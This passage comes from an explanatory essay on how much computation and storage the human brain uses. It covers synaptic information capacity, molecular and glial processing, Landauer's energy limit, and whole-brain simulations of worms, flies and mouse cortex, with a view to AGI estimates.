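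Bartol and colleagues called 26 a minimum, because measurement errors may account for some of the difference within pairs. But 17 pairs is a small sample, and the answer depends on the method. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalyzed ten of the pairs and found 24 sizes, or 4.1 to 4.59 bits. The two counts are close partly by luck, because the new analysis used both a larger typical difference within pairs (12 percent) and a wider range of sizes (163-fold), and the effects largely canceled out.

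Other estimates are lower. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, a 2023 study of several mammals, gives 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine, and 2.7 to 2.8 bits for spine volume in the rat hippocampus. *Attractor neural networks with double well synapses* cites experiments in which synapses seemed to switch between two strengths, which would be one bit per synapse.

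| Estimate | Bits per synapse | Storage for 10¹⁴ synapses | Storage for 10¹⁵ synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strengths | 1 | 13 terabytes | 130 terabytes |
| *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* | 1.9 to 3.4 | 24 to 43 terabytes | 240 to 430 terabytes |
| Samavat and colleagues | 4.1 to 4.59 | 51 to 57 terabytes | 510 to 570 terabytes |
| Bartol and colleagues | 4.7 | 59 terabytes | 590 terabytes |

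The number of synapses affects the total more than the bits per synapse do. At 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ synapses hold 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, near the top of the range Turing quoted in 1950.

These totals don't include the wiring. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) allows about 5 bytes, or 40 bits, to identify the neuron a synapse belongs to. This is close to Zador's 37 bits and more than eight times the space needed for the synapse's strength. A program would need 500 to 5,000 terabytes to store one such label for every synapse, unless it could regenerate the wiring from a rule.

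The brain might also store memories by changing which neurons connect. *Cellular computation and cognition* gives a figure of 10²⁰ bits for a table of every possible connection among 10¹⁰ cortical neurons. Nearly all the entries would be zeros, so a list of the connections that exist would be tens of thousands of times shorter. The article's smaller example lets each neuron make or withdraw connections with ten others and adds only 10¹¹ bits, which is negligible compared with the bits needed for the synaptic strengths.

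None of these figures measures how much a person can remember. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that counting the possible states of a synapse gives only an upper limit on what a network can store and retrieve through its spikes.

### Unreliable synapses and chaos

A synapse's strength may be precise, but each use of it is not. When a synapse releases neurotransmitter for only one spike in ten, the receiving neuron learns very little about the strength from any single spike. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many spikes it takes to average out this randomness to the precision they had measured. If p is the probability of release and CV is the standard deviation as a fraction of the average, the number is

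n = (1 − p) / (p × CV²)

With p = 0.1 and CV = 0.083, this gives 1,306 spikes, or about 22 minutes at one spike per second. With p = 0.5, it gives 145 spikes, or under two and a half minutes. They propose that the synapse does this averaging itself, through slow chemical reactions that adjust its size.

The randomness might be useful. Bartol and colleagues compare it to dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of an artificial network during training to keep the network from fitting its examples too closely. Either way, a program can imitate the randomness with little computation.

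Chaos looks like a more serious problem, because even tiny errors in a chaotic system grow quickly. *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems* (Izhikevich and Edelman, 2008) describes a simulation of a million neurons and almost half a billion synapses in which changing one spike reorganized the firing. On average, the overall activity took 400 milliseconds to diverge by one standard deviation from an unchanged run, and larger networks diverged faster. Adding a single small input to a neuron, rather than a whole spike, often had no effect.

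Izhikevich and Edelman offered two opposite readings. Individual spikes may be too volatile to matter, so that only the statistics of firing count, or every spike may help determine what the brain does next. To support the second reading, they cited experiments in which people could feel the stimulation of a single nerve fiber for touch, and others in which stimulating single neurons in rats affected the rats' responses.

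Both readings can be partly right. One spike may well change which word a person says next without changing how well the person can speak. The simulation also had no noise or sensory input during the test. To start its activity, the researchers had earlier made every synapse release at random about once per second, causing almost half a billion small disturbances per second in total. Real synapses release at random all the time, so if someone could run a real brain twice from the same starting point, the two runs would probably diverge within a fraction of a second.

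An ability that a person can rely on therefore can't depend on one exact sequence of spikes. Someone who multiplies 17 by 6 on two different mornings gets 102 both times, though the spikes are surely different. A machine that matches the ability has to reach the right answers about as often as a person does, but its internal activity can differ from the person's. Reproducing the exact sequence of spikes would require more digits the longer the machine ran, because a small error can grow at every step. Siegelmann and Sontag's networks need more bits for longer runs for the same reason. Even a perfect copy of a particular brain would soon produce different spikes from the original.

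Chaos may be useful in itself. *Presence of a Chaotic Region at the Sleep-Wake Transition* cites arguments that irregular firing lets a large network respond to new input much faster than its individual neurons could. If so, a machine might need some chaos too, but Izhikevich and Edelman produced chaos with 60 ordinary digital processors.

It is harder to say which features of the activity a model must preserve. Researchers can get some indication by repeating the same input and seeing what stays the same in the activity, as with Meister's retinal cell. For most of the cortex, they can't control the input well enough to do this.

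## The objection from molecules, glia and chemical signals, and the limit set by energy

A typical cell contains about a billion protein molecules of around 10,000 kinds. In a neuron, these include the channels, receptors and pumps behind every electrical signal. Models that track only voltages and spikes leave out the rest of the chemistry, on the assumption that it just keeps the cell alive and slowly adjusts its settings. If this chemistry also does much of the brain's information processing, estimates of the brain's computation based on spikes could be too low by many powers of ten.

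### Chemical switches

*How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (Thagard, 2002) describes cells as computers made of proteins. Many proteins act as switches. An enzyme turns another protein on or off by attaching a phosphate group (a few atoms, including one of phosphorus), and that protein may then switch others. Each active enzyme can switch hundreds of molecules, so a faint signal at the cell's surface can cause a large response inside. Thagard cites a 1997 proof by Marcelo Magnasco that chemical reactions can compute anything a Turing machine can. Like the theorem of McCulloch and Pitts, the proof shows what the parts could do in principle but not what they do in a brain.

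The most convincing examples come from synapses. When calcium enters a spine, it activates an enzyme called CaMKII. Copies of this enzyme can then attach phosphate groups to one another, which keeps them active after the calcium has gone. Their continued activity helps determine whether the synapse becomes stronger. According to *A spatial model of autophosphorylation of CaMKII*, a spine holds only ten to a few hundred of the signaling proteins involved. With so few molecules, chance matters and the usual equations for concentrations become unreliable, so the model follows individual molecules.

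Carlsmith cites a 2014 paper in which the neuroscientist Upinder Bhalla estimated that each neuron performs about 10⁶ chemical "computations per second". For 10¹¹ neurons, that is 10¹⁷ per second, the top of Carlsmith's range for the whole brain. A chemical computation isn't a FLOP, but if imitating each one took 100 FLOP, the total would be 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, still far below the best-known estimates based on molecules.

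### Counting proteins and microtubules

Thagard got a much higher figure by treating every protein in the brain as a small processor. A billion proteins in each of 100 billion neurons is 10²⁰ proteins, though Thagard wrote 10¹⁷. He then multiplied by a million, supposing that hormones might let one neuron influence a million others, and arrived at 10²³ calculations per second. Correcting the first multiplication would give 10²⁶.

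Neither figure means much. The million is a guess at how many neurons a hormone reaches, not how many proteins each protein affects. The calculation contains no rate, so it doesn't measure how often a protein acts. Thagard's main argument doesn't depend on a large number, though. He argued that chemistry shapes emotion and that emotion shapes thinking, and he had good evidence for both.

The physicist Jack Tuszynski (2006) estimated the brain's computation from its microtubules, which are hollow protein tubes that stiffen a cell and serve as tracks for moving material around it. He supposed that each building block has 32 possible states. A tube has 1,250 rings of 13 blocks each, or 16,250 blocks. He estimated that each tube stores about 100 kilobytes and the whole brain 10¹⁹ bytes, then assumed that the states change about every nanosecond, which gives 10²⁸ FLOP/s.

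A block with 32 states stores 5 bits, so a tube would hold about 10 kilobytes. The figure of 100 kilobytes may come from counting 32 states as 32 bits. A much larger problem is that the last step counts every change of state as a useful operation. Even for the V100 chip, whose transistors are known to compute, counting one FLOP per transistor per cycle overestimates performance by a factor of 200,000. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) also question why animals would need large brains, which use so much energy, if microtubules had this much capacity.

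Thagard's and Tuszynski's figures both appear in a list of estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom compiled. AI Impacts (2015) reproduced the list but warned that some entries do not look credible even on the surface.

### Quantum proposals

Microtubules are also part of the best-known quantum theory of the mind. In *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules*, Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff propose that the building blocks of microtubules enter superpositions, which are quantum combinations of several states. They hold that the collapse of these superpositions is essential for consciousness.

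If brains did use quantum computation, estimates in FLOP/s would be useless. The computation needed to simulate a general quantum system on an ordinary computer can double with each added qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that one qubit per microtubule would give the brain 10¹⁶ qubits. Even if the quantum effects stayed inside single cells, each cell would be a quantum computer with 130,000 qubits.

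The physicist Max Tegmark replied in 2000 that contact with their warm, wet surroundings would destroy superpositions in the brain within 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹³ seconds. That is far too quick to affect neurons, which work over milliseconds, at least ten billion times longer. Defenders of the theory answer that cells may somehow protect superpositions. Nobody has shown that cells do this for long enough to affect thinking, and no known human ability needs a quantum explanation. It is therefore reasonable to leave quantum computation out of an estimate, although this doesn't prove that it plays no part in the brain.

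### Memories inside the cell

Some researchers think that molecules inside neurons store memories, either instead of synapse strengths or in addition to them. In 2014 Fredrik Johansson and colleagues trained single Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, by stimulating their input fibers directly. The cells learned to pause their firing at the right moment after a signal. Because the input contained no information about timing, the researchers concluded that the timing mechanism was inside the cell. In 2018 David Glanzman's team took RNA from sea slugs that had become more sensitive after electric shocks and injected it into untrained slugs. These slugs then withdrew for longer when touched.

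The Purkinje experiment is better evidence than the RNA experiment because it isolates something specific that one cell learned. The RNA might simply have made the slugs' neurons more excitable without transferring a particular memory.

Molecular memory would affect storage more than computation. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses had 100 bytes of molecular memory, the total would be 10,000 terabytes, about 170 times the 59 terabytes that Bartol's measurements imply for synaptic strengths. But a stored number takes no arithmetic until something reads or changes it. For example, a program could imitate the trained Purkinje cell by storing an interval and running a timer.

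### Chemicals that spread

Neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom counted about 10 known major neurotransmitters and more than 200 known neuromodulators, chemicals that change how cells respond to other signals. Many neuromodulators are neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Oxytocin, for example, affects social bonding and maternal behavior. Thagard notes that the effects of neuropeptides can last for hours or days.

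Chemical signals clearly matter to behavior. Drugs that act on serotonin or dopamine change people's moods, and moods affect thinking. Thagard cites experiments in which small gifts or pleasant music influenced how people judged their own competence and the quality of political leaders. He also cites a theory that links good moods to higher dopamine levels and, through them, to more flexible thinking. A machine that learns as people do may need something with the same function as these chemicals, such as a signal that makes it learn more from surprising results.

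Simulating these chemical signals should take fairly little computation, because a chemical that spreads can't deliver a separate message to each cell. One release of dopamine is detectable up to about 20 micrometers away, and half of it is gone in a tenth of a second. Nitric oxide, a gas that passes through membranes, reaches 100 to 200 micrometers. A program can therefore divide the brain into small cubes and store one concentration per chemical in each. Cubes 20 micrometers wide would divide a 1.4-liter brain into 1.75 × 10¹¹ parts. With 200 chemicals, ten updates per second and 10 FLOP per update, the total is 3.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. This is higher than Carlsmith's central figure but well within his range. It is also an overestimate, because most of the 200 chemicals could be simulated with larger cubes or slower updates.

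The additional code is small too. A table with one byte for the effect of each of 200 chemicals on each of the 3,313 cell types in Siletti's atlas would take about 660,000 bytes. Anyone who wanted to copy a real brain would have to measure those effects, which would be a huge job.

### Astrocytes

Many of the brain's non-neuronal cells are glia, which biologists long regarded as support cells. Later counts found about as many non-neuronal cells as neurons, far fewer than the 10 to 50 glia per neuron that Thagard had reported. The glia most likely to take part in thinking are astrocytes, star-shaped cells whose fine branches touch synapses. They respond to activity with slow waves of calcium instead of spikes, and can release chemicals that excite or inhibit nearby neurons.

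Yu Mu and colleagues found a clear case of this in 2019. They held young zebrafish in place and showed them moving patterns that simulated swimming forward. When the patterns stopped responding to the fish's attempts to swim, the fish tried harder for a while and then gave up. Neurons that release noradrenaline responded to the failed attempts, and calcium built up in a group of astrocytes until these cells triggered neurons that suppress swimming. Disabling the astrocytes kept fish from giving up in the normal way, and activating them artificially made fish stop swimming.

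So glia can do part of a computation that controls behavior, and a model of the fish that included only neurons would get this behavior wrong. But the astrocytes' part is simple. They keep a running total of recent failures, which a program could do with a few FLOP per second.

A 2025 model by Leo Kozachkov, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Dmitry Krotov gives astrocytes a much larger role. In it, an astrocyte's contacts with different synapses affect one another, and the strengths of these interactions store memories. The number of memories the network can store per neuron rises as the network grows, whereas in earlier biologically plausible models of this type it stayed constant. The model is mathematical, and nobody has yet found memories stored this way in an animal.

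How much computation astrocytes add depends on which version is right:

- If each contact with a synapse needs one running total, updated ten times per second, then 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ contacts take 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.
- If every pair of an astrocyte's contacts has its own interaction, the figure is much higher. An astrocyte with a million contacts has 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. Dividing 10¹⁴ synapses among such astrocytes gives 10⁸ of them, so updating every pair just once per second takes 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

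The second figure is almost certainly too high for a real brain, because calcium spreads along an astrocyte's branches and has no separate route between each pair of contacts. The figure still shows that a slow process can require a lot of computation if it has enough parts.

### Levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computation and storage needed to copy a particular brain into a computer at successive levels of detail.

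| What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Storage in terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Spikes of each neuron and states of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| Voltages and ion channels in each compartment | 10²² | 10,000 |
| Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
| Concentrations of proteins and gene activity as well | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ |
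| Locations of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ |
| Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

These figures are rough, and the one for voltages looks ten times too high on its own assumptions. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 1,000 FLOP per millisecond for each of 10¹⁵ compartments, which comes to 10²¹ FLOP/s, but they seem to have counted the 1,000 FLOP for every tenth of a millisecond. The highest figure, 10⁴³ FLOP/s, is so large mainly because single molecules move so fast that the model needs 10¹⁵ updates per second. In a 2018 talk, Henry Markram, who founded Blue Brain, gave 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s for a molecular simulation of the human brain. That is more than ten trillion times lower, so knowing only that a simulation is molecular does little to narrow down how much computation it needs.

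Whether an emulation has to go so far down the table depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that there is a level below which the details stop mattering. A computer's logic operations depend on electric currents, but a program that emulates the computer only needs to track the bits. In a turbulent fluid, small swirls keep changing the large ones, so a simulation has to include them. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has scale separation, and say that copying a brain is infeasible if it doesn't.

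Some evidence supports separation at the level of voltages. Spieler's team imitated a compartmental model of a neuron with 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, while the corrected voltage row allows 10¹⁰ per neuron. Something similar has worked for the chemistry of a synapse. The editorial *Influence of Inter- and Intra-Synaptic Factors on Information Processing in the Brain* describes how Hu and colleagues built a detailed model of calcium at a synapse, then replaced it with one that needs much less computation and accurately summarizes how the detailed model's output depends on its input. In both cases, though, the replacement reproduces another model, which may itself have left something out.

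In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop on brain emulation, the favored models ranged from spiking neurons, at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, to models that track small molecules, at 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Two participants thought a less detailed model might be enough. Two others thought the first emulations might need the states or locations of protein complexes, but that later ones could mostly omit them once people understood the basics. John Fiala, who drew up the levels of detail, thought that capturing the full contribution of ion channels, proteins and random synapses would probably require at least the small-molecule level.

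The attendees were thinking of copying a particular brain, so AGI may need less molecular detail than they expected.

### Only signals leave the cell

The main reply to the molecular estimates is that chemistry inside a cell can affect behavior only by changing the signals the cell sends, which is also the reasoning behind counting spikes. This is sound as long as the signals include slow chemical ones and the model matches them over the long term. But most tests of neuron models last for seconds or minutes. If a molecule takes hours to change a neuron's response, its effect would appear constant in such a test, and the model could score well without including the molecule.

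It is harder to justify inferring that the chemistry inside a neuron does something simple from how little information goes in and out. If a neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses and each receives one spike per second, timed to the millisecond, about 10,000 to 100,000 bits arrive per second and perhaps 10 leave. Several of Carlsmith's experts took such numbers as a sign that the neuron's task is simple, but Carlsmith points out that processing a few bits can require enormous computation. Finding the two prime factors of RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits, took the equivalent of 900 years on one processor core.

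Neurons don't appear to factor large numbers. Carlsmith suspects that this is a good argument, but nobody has derived a numerical estimate from it. For now, it narrows down what a model has to reproduce without limiting how hard that might be.

### Slow, imprecise and rare processes

A second group of replies concerns the chemistry itself, much of which is slow. Signals that depend on diffusion inside the cell take seconds or longer, and biologists call gene activity "rapid" when it responds within minutes. A person who answers a question in two seconds can't have relied on newly made proteins to do so. Other processes are rare. Adult humans seem to gain at most hundreds of new neurons per day, so even if a program used 10¹⁵ FLOP for each of 500 new neurons per day, the average would be only about 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

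Even if molecules act slowly, simulating them could take a lot of computation because there are so many. If the brain's neurons contain 10²⁰ proteins and each does one important thing per hour, that makes 3 × 10¹⁶ events per second, at least 30 times the number of spikes arriving at synapses per second. But molecules of one kind in one place are interchangeable, so a program can usually track how many are active without tracking which ones. With 10,000 kinds of protein in each of 10¹¹ neurons, the program would track 10¹⁵ quantities. Updating each once per second at 10 FLOP takes 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, compared with 10²⁶ FLOP/s for Thagard's corrected calculation.

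Learning is the hardest case for these replies. A synapse can keep a molecular record of recent activity without any change in its strength, then become stronger if dopamine arrives soon afterward. An experimenter who measured only the strength would see one slow change. A model would have to update the hidden record at every spike, and some forms of learning depend on differences in spike timing of a few milliseconds. The cost depends on how simple the record is:

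| What each of 10¹⁴ synapses needs | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| 10 hidden variables, updated at each spike (0.1 to 1 per second), 1 FLOP each | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| The same variables, updated every millisecond | 10¹⁸ |
| 100 individual molecules, updated every millisecond, 10 FLOP each | 10²⁰ |

The first row is the most realistic if summaries that need little computation, like the one Hu's team built, also work for learning. But nobody knows how much information a synapse has to store during learning.

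### The limit set by energy

We can use physics to check the highest estimates without knowing what the molecules do. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases heat. Erasing a bit means setting it to zero whatever its value was, which leaves no record of that value in memory. Ordinary computers erase information constantly. For example, if an AND operation gives 0, any of three pairs of inputs could have produced it.

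The minimum heat per erased bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature above absolute zero and ln 2 is about 0.693. Body temperature is about 310 kelvins, and the brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second:

- 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 = 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit
- 20 / (3.0 × 10⁻²¹) = about 7 × 10²¹ erased bits per second

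Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, gives a limit more than twice as high, 1.6 × 10²², because he uses 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. This is probably a mistake, since the formula gives that value if you use the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm.

If every operation erases at least one bit, the limit rules out the largest molecular estimates as descriptions of what the brain computes. Thagard's 10²³ calculations per second would need at least 300 watts, and Tuszynski's 10²⁸ would need at least 30 megawatts. The limit may be even tighter, because *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates that a FLOP on N-bit numbers erases between N and N log N bits. For 32-bit numbers that is 32 to 160 bits, so the brain's 20 watts would allow only 4 × 10¹⁹ to 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

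The limit doesn't apply to the computation needed to simulate the brain's physics. A cup of cooling coffee gives off about as much heat as a brain, yet tracking its molecules would take far more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Nearly all of that arithmetic would simulate molecular motion that performs no computation. Simulating every molecule in the brain could therefore take 10⁴³ FLOP/s without violating Landauer's principle, but most of that arithmetic can't correspond to information processing by the brain.

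### How close the brain comes to the limit

The brain probably works far below the limit. Sandberg quotes 10⁻¹⁴ joules for sending one signal across a synapse, over three million times the minimum for erasing a bit. In a simple model of spiking networks by Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf, the network loses about one bit of information per spike. From this, Sandberg estimates that 10¹¹ neurons, each firing once per second, would lose 10¹¹ bits per second, and erasing those would take less than a billionth of a watt.

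By contrast, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) concludes that the brain uses only 1.26 times the minimum energy. It assumes the brain performs up to 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and erases 128 bits per operation, which would take at least 2.37 watts. It compares this with the roughly 3 watts it assigns to computing and communication. The close match depends on the assumed FLOP/s, so it isn't evidence that the brain computes that much. Sandberg warned that anyone who assumes a number of operations first can get any energy figure they like.

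The energy limit covers only operations that lose information. A reversible computer, which could undo each of its steps, could in principle use far less energy per step. Brains seem poorly suited to reversible computing, because it works best when it is slow and nearly free of errors, while neurons are noisy and give off heat at every spike.

The other gap is that erased bits don't convert neatly into FLOPs. A soap film on a wire frame settles into a shape with a very small area and gives off hardly any heat, but a computer may need millions of FLOPs to find the same shape. If some process in the brain solves problems the way the film does, a digital machine might need more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s to copy it, although a different method might solve the same problem with much less computation. For reasons like this, Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but he thinks it unlikely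 that a machine would need more FLOP/s than the limit suggests. Some of the experts he consulted were quite confident that it wouldn't.

Real computers use much more energy than Landauer's minimum. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a digital computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of humanity's total power use. Sandberg calculated that Krauss's figure implies about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second on the average computer of the time, which is above most estimates for the brain. He noted that a graphics card then on sale used 0.04 billionths of a joule per FLOP. At that rate, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take 40 kilowatts, and 10²¹ FLOP/s would take 40 gigawatts.

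## How much detail simulated nervous systems have needed

Researchers can also test which biological details matter by simulating a nervous system without some of them and seeing whether it still works. They have tried this with animals from worms to mice, and with networks as large as a human brain. The results are easy to misread because a simulation can contain billions of neurons without doing anything that a brain does. For each simulation, it helps to ask which neuron model the researchers used, what activity or behavior they reproduced, and how much they had to adjust the simulation to reproduce it.

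Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed attempts to simulate the nervous systems of five species in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They use the word "emulation" only for a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal steps. AGI doesn't have to meet that standard, since a machine could reach the right answers by other steps. They conclude that nobody yet knows which biological details an emulation needs. Two of the five authors, Philip Shiu and Anton Arkhipov, helped build models that the report covers, and Shiu holds equity in the company Eon Systems, so the review isn't entirely independent.

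### Many settings for one rhythm

A cluster of about 30 neurons drives the rhythmic movements of a crab's or lobster's stomach. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated the core of this circuit with three model neurons, each with a single voltage and several kinds of ion channel. They tried more than 20 million combinations of neuron properties and synapse strengths. About 450,000 of these produced a rhythm that met every criterion taken from real animals. The successful combinations differed widely, and the same synapse could be weak in one and strong in another. Marder's group later found two- to fourfold differences between real crabs in the channels of the same neuron.

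Many different settings will work, which should make it easier to build a working machine. But a model can also match a brain's recorded activity with the wrong settings, so a match doesn't establish how that brain works. Zanichelli and colleagues raise this problem about much larger simulations, where researchers have far more settings to adjust and far fewer measurements to check them against.

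### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986. The map took about 15 years to make, combined sections from several worms, and showed roughly 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 connections to muscles. An ordinary home computer can run a simulation of that size, but nobody has built one that reproduces the worm's full range of behavior.

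OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that crawls. Its neurons send signals to the body, but the body sends nothing back. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, includes that feedback. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons as compartmental models, with segments less than two thousandths of a millimeter long and 14 types of ion channel. The simulated worm zigzags toward an attractive chemical, as real worms do.

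BAAIWorm's developers could match only five of their model neurons to electrical recordings, and they set the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. They had no measurements of synapse strength, so they used an optimization program to find strengths that reproduced the correlations in recorded brain activity. When they removed the neurons' branches, the synapses or the gap junctions, the worm no longer moved forward properly. This model therefore depends on those parts, but nobody readjusted the remaining parts to compensate, so a simpler model might still work.

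Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, blames missing data for the lack of good worm and fly models. As Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, points out, hardware from the 1980s could already run about 2,000 simple model neurons. The data on the worm is poor in several ways:

- The wiring map doesn't give the strength of each synapse, and as many as 40 to 50 percent of the connections can differ between two worms of the same age.
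- The best recordings cover about half the neurons, for minutes at a time.
- Most of the neurons are thought to use graded signals instead of spikes, and researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few.
- The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, which carry signals outside the synapses. When Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs, the signals often didn't go where the wiring map predicted.

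Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained general-purpose networks, with no biological detail, on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict the worms' brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. The researchers estimated that extending this to two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

The explanation from missing data is convincing, but it doesn't fully answer the view that neurons are complicated. If every worm neuron were the same simple unit, the wiring map and a few general settings might be enough. The more individual details matter, the more data a model needs. The worm may also be an unusually hard case. The biologists who mapped it sorted its 302 neurons into 118 classes, so it has very few copies of each type, while a larger brain can repeat one type millions of times.

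### The fly

A complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, has made much better models possible. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues used the map to simulate more than 127,400 neurons with about 50 million synapses. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a point neuron whose voltage drifts back toward its resting level between inputs. The number of synapses between two neurons determines how strongly one affects the other. Whether a neuron excites or inhibits others depends on which neurotransmitter it is predicted to release.

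That left one number to fit, the strength of a single synapse, which is the same everywhere in the model. Shiu's team chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times per second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart fired at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

The team then activated and silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of 164 predictions, 91 percent were correct. One correct prediction, that a group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, was new. The model also reproduced the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae. This is a better test than feeding, because the team hadn't used grooming to set the synapse strength.

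A success rate of 91 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how many predictions were easy, such as predicting that a neuron has no effect. The model also covers little of what a fly does. Its neurons are silent until the researchers stimulate some of them, whereas a real brain is always active. It leaves out gap junctions, learning and nearly all the slower effects of neuromodulators. Schons compares such models to a model of how a bird flaps its wings in a constant wind. Still, the fly model's results are the best evidence from any whole-brain simulation that simple neurons with accurate wiring can reproduce some of a brain's functions.

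The model needs very little computation. Zanichelli and colleagues quote figures of about 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, so 127,400 of them take 5 × 10⁸ to 5 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. Karpathy's small chatbot uses more than that to write ten tokens per second. The rules fit on a page, while the wiring takes about 100 megabytes if each synapse needs 17 bits to identify the receiving neuron. This matches Eugen Leitl's description of a brain simulation with almost no code and all its complexity in the data.

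Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used even less realistic neurons in a model of the fly's visual system, also published in 2024. The model's roughly 45,000 neurons pass on graded signals instead of spikes. The team took the wiring of a small region from electron microscope images and repeated it across 721 columns of the visual field. They didn't know the strength of each type of connection or how fast each type of neuron responds, so they trained these settings by gradient descent until the network could detect motion in film clips.

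The training used no recordings of neurons, but many of the model's neurons came to respond like their counterparts in real flies. For example, T4 and T5 neurons became sensitive to the direction of movement. When the team scrambled the wiring or changed which synapses were inhibitory, the results got much worse. This suggests that wiring and a task can together determine much of what each neuron does, even when the neurons are very simple.

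Simulated flies with bodies look more impressive, but they can be weaker evidence about the brain. NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body with 65 segments, can walk, groom itself and follow a scent around obstacles. Its developers have connected it to Lappalainen's visual model so that it can see and follow another fly. Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues built a different body that walks and flies realistically, but its controller is an ordinary artificial network trained to imitate real flies. If a whole-brain model is connected to such a body but a separately trained controller moves the legs, lifelike walking is evidence that the controller works. A better test of the brain model would be to change its wiring and see whether the behavior changes as it does in a real fly with the same change.

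In May 2026 the Allen Institute, the Seattle research organization where Arkhipov works, reported an estimate that full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish could be three to eight years away. As of late 2025, nobody had run a fly brain model in which all the neurons had their normal background activity.

### One patch of mouse cortex, built twice

None of these projects compared simple and detailed neurons in the same network. The closest to a controlled comparison is a model of mouse visual cortex that Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute published in 2020. They built two versions, each with about 230,000 neurons. In the detailed version, the roughly 50,000 neurons in the center are compartmental models, and point neurons surround them to prevent distortions at the edge. In the simple version, all are point neurons.

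The Allen Institute's *About the model* page explains that every neuron in one version has a counterpart in the other, with the same position and connections. Both versions receive input from 17,400 simulated cells of the thalamus, which turn any film into spikes. The researchers adjusted the synapse strengths using a single trial, which showed half a second of gray screen and half a second of moving stripes, and then tested the model on other images.

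In both versions, firing rates and sensitivity to the direction of movement were similar to those recorded in mice. According to *Brain Modeling ToolKit*, a paper on the software, simulating one second of activity took slightly more than an hour on 384 processor cores for the detailed version and about three minutes on one core for the simple version. The detailed version therefore used more than 7,000 times as much processor time, with no obvious improvement in firing rates or direction sensitivity.

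This result doesn't show that dendrites are unimportant. The detailed neurons had voltage-sensitive channels only at the cell body. Their dendrites were passive cables, so the comparison couldn't test the effects of dendritic spikes or of the NMDA currents that made a single neuron so hard for Beniaguev's team to imitate. The model also didn't learn or control behavior, which may be what active dendrites are for.

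The researchers also adjusted each version to produce realistic activity. *Brain Modeling ToolKit* gives another example of such adjustment. It describes a network of 12,500 neurons with up to 264 compartments each, a second version that replaces them with point neurons, and a third that replaces each whole population with a single firing rate. After adjustments to the synapses, all three versions produced waves of activity about 20 times per second. Because even the simplest version could be adjusted to produce these waves, producing them is weak evidence that a model has captured how the neurons work.

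Results were more mixed for an earlier Allen Institute model of 45,000 neurons in one layer of the same area. After extreme simplification, it still did reasonably well on many measurements, but its numerical agreement with the experiments worsened. Explaining the recordings requires the better fit, though a machine that only has to recognize objects may not need it.

The errors found in the 2020 model seem to come more from its wiring than from its neurons. In 2023 Atle Rimehaug and colleagues found that the model didn't match another kind of measurement, the pattern of electric currents across the layers of the cortex. They improved the match by changing synapse strengths and adding feedback from other areas. Similarly, Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann had simulated about 80,000 integrate-and-fire neurons in 2014 and shown that the number of connections between cortical layers could by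 itself explain much of the difference in the layers' firing rates.

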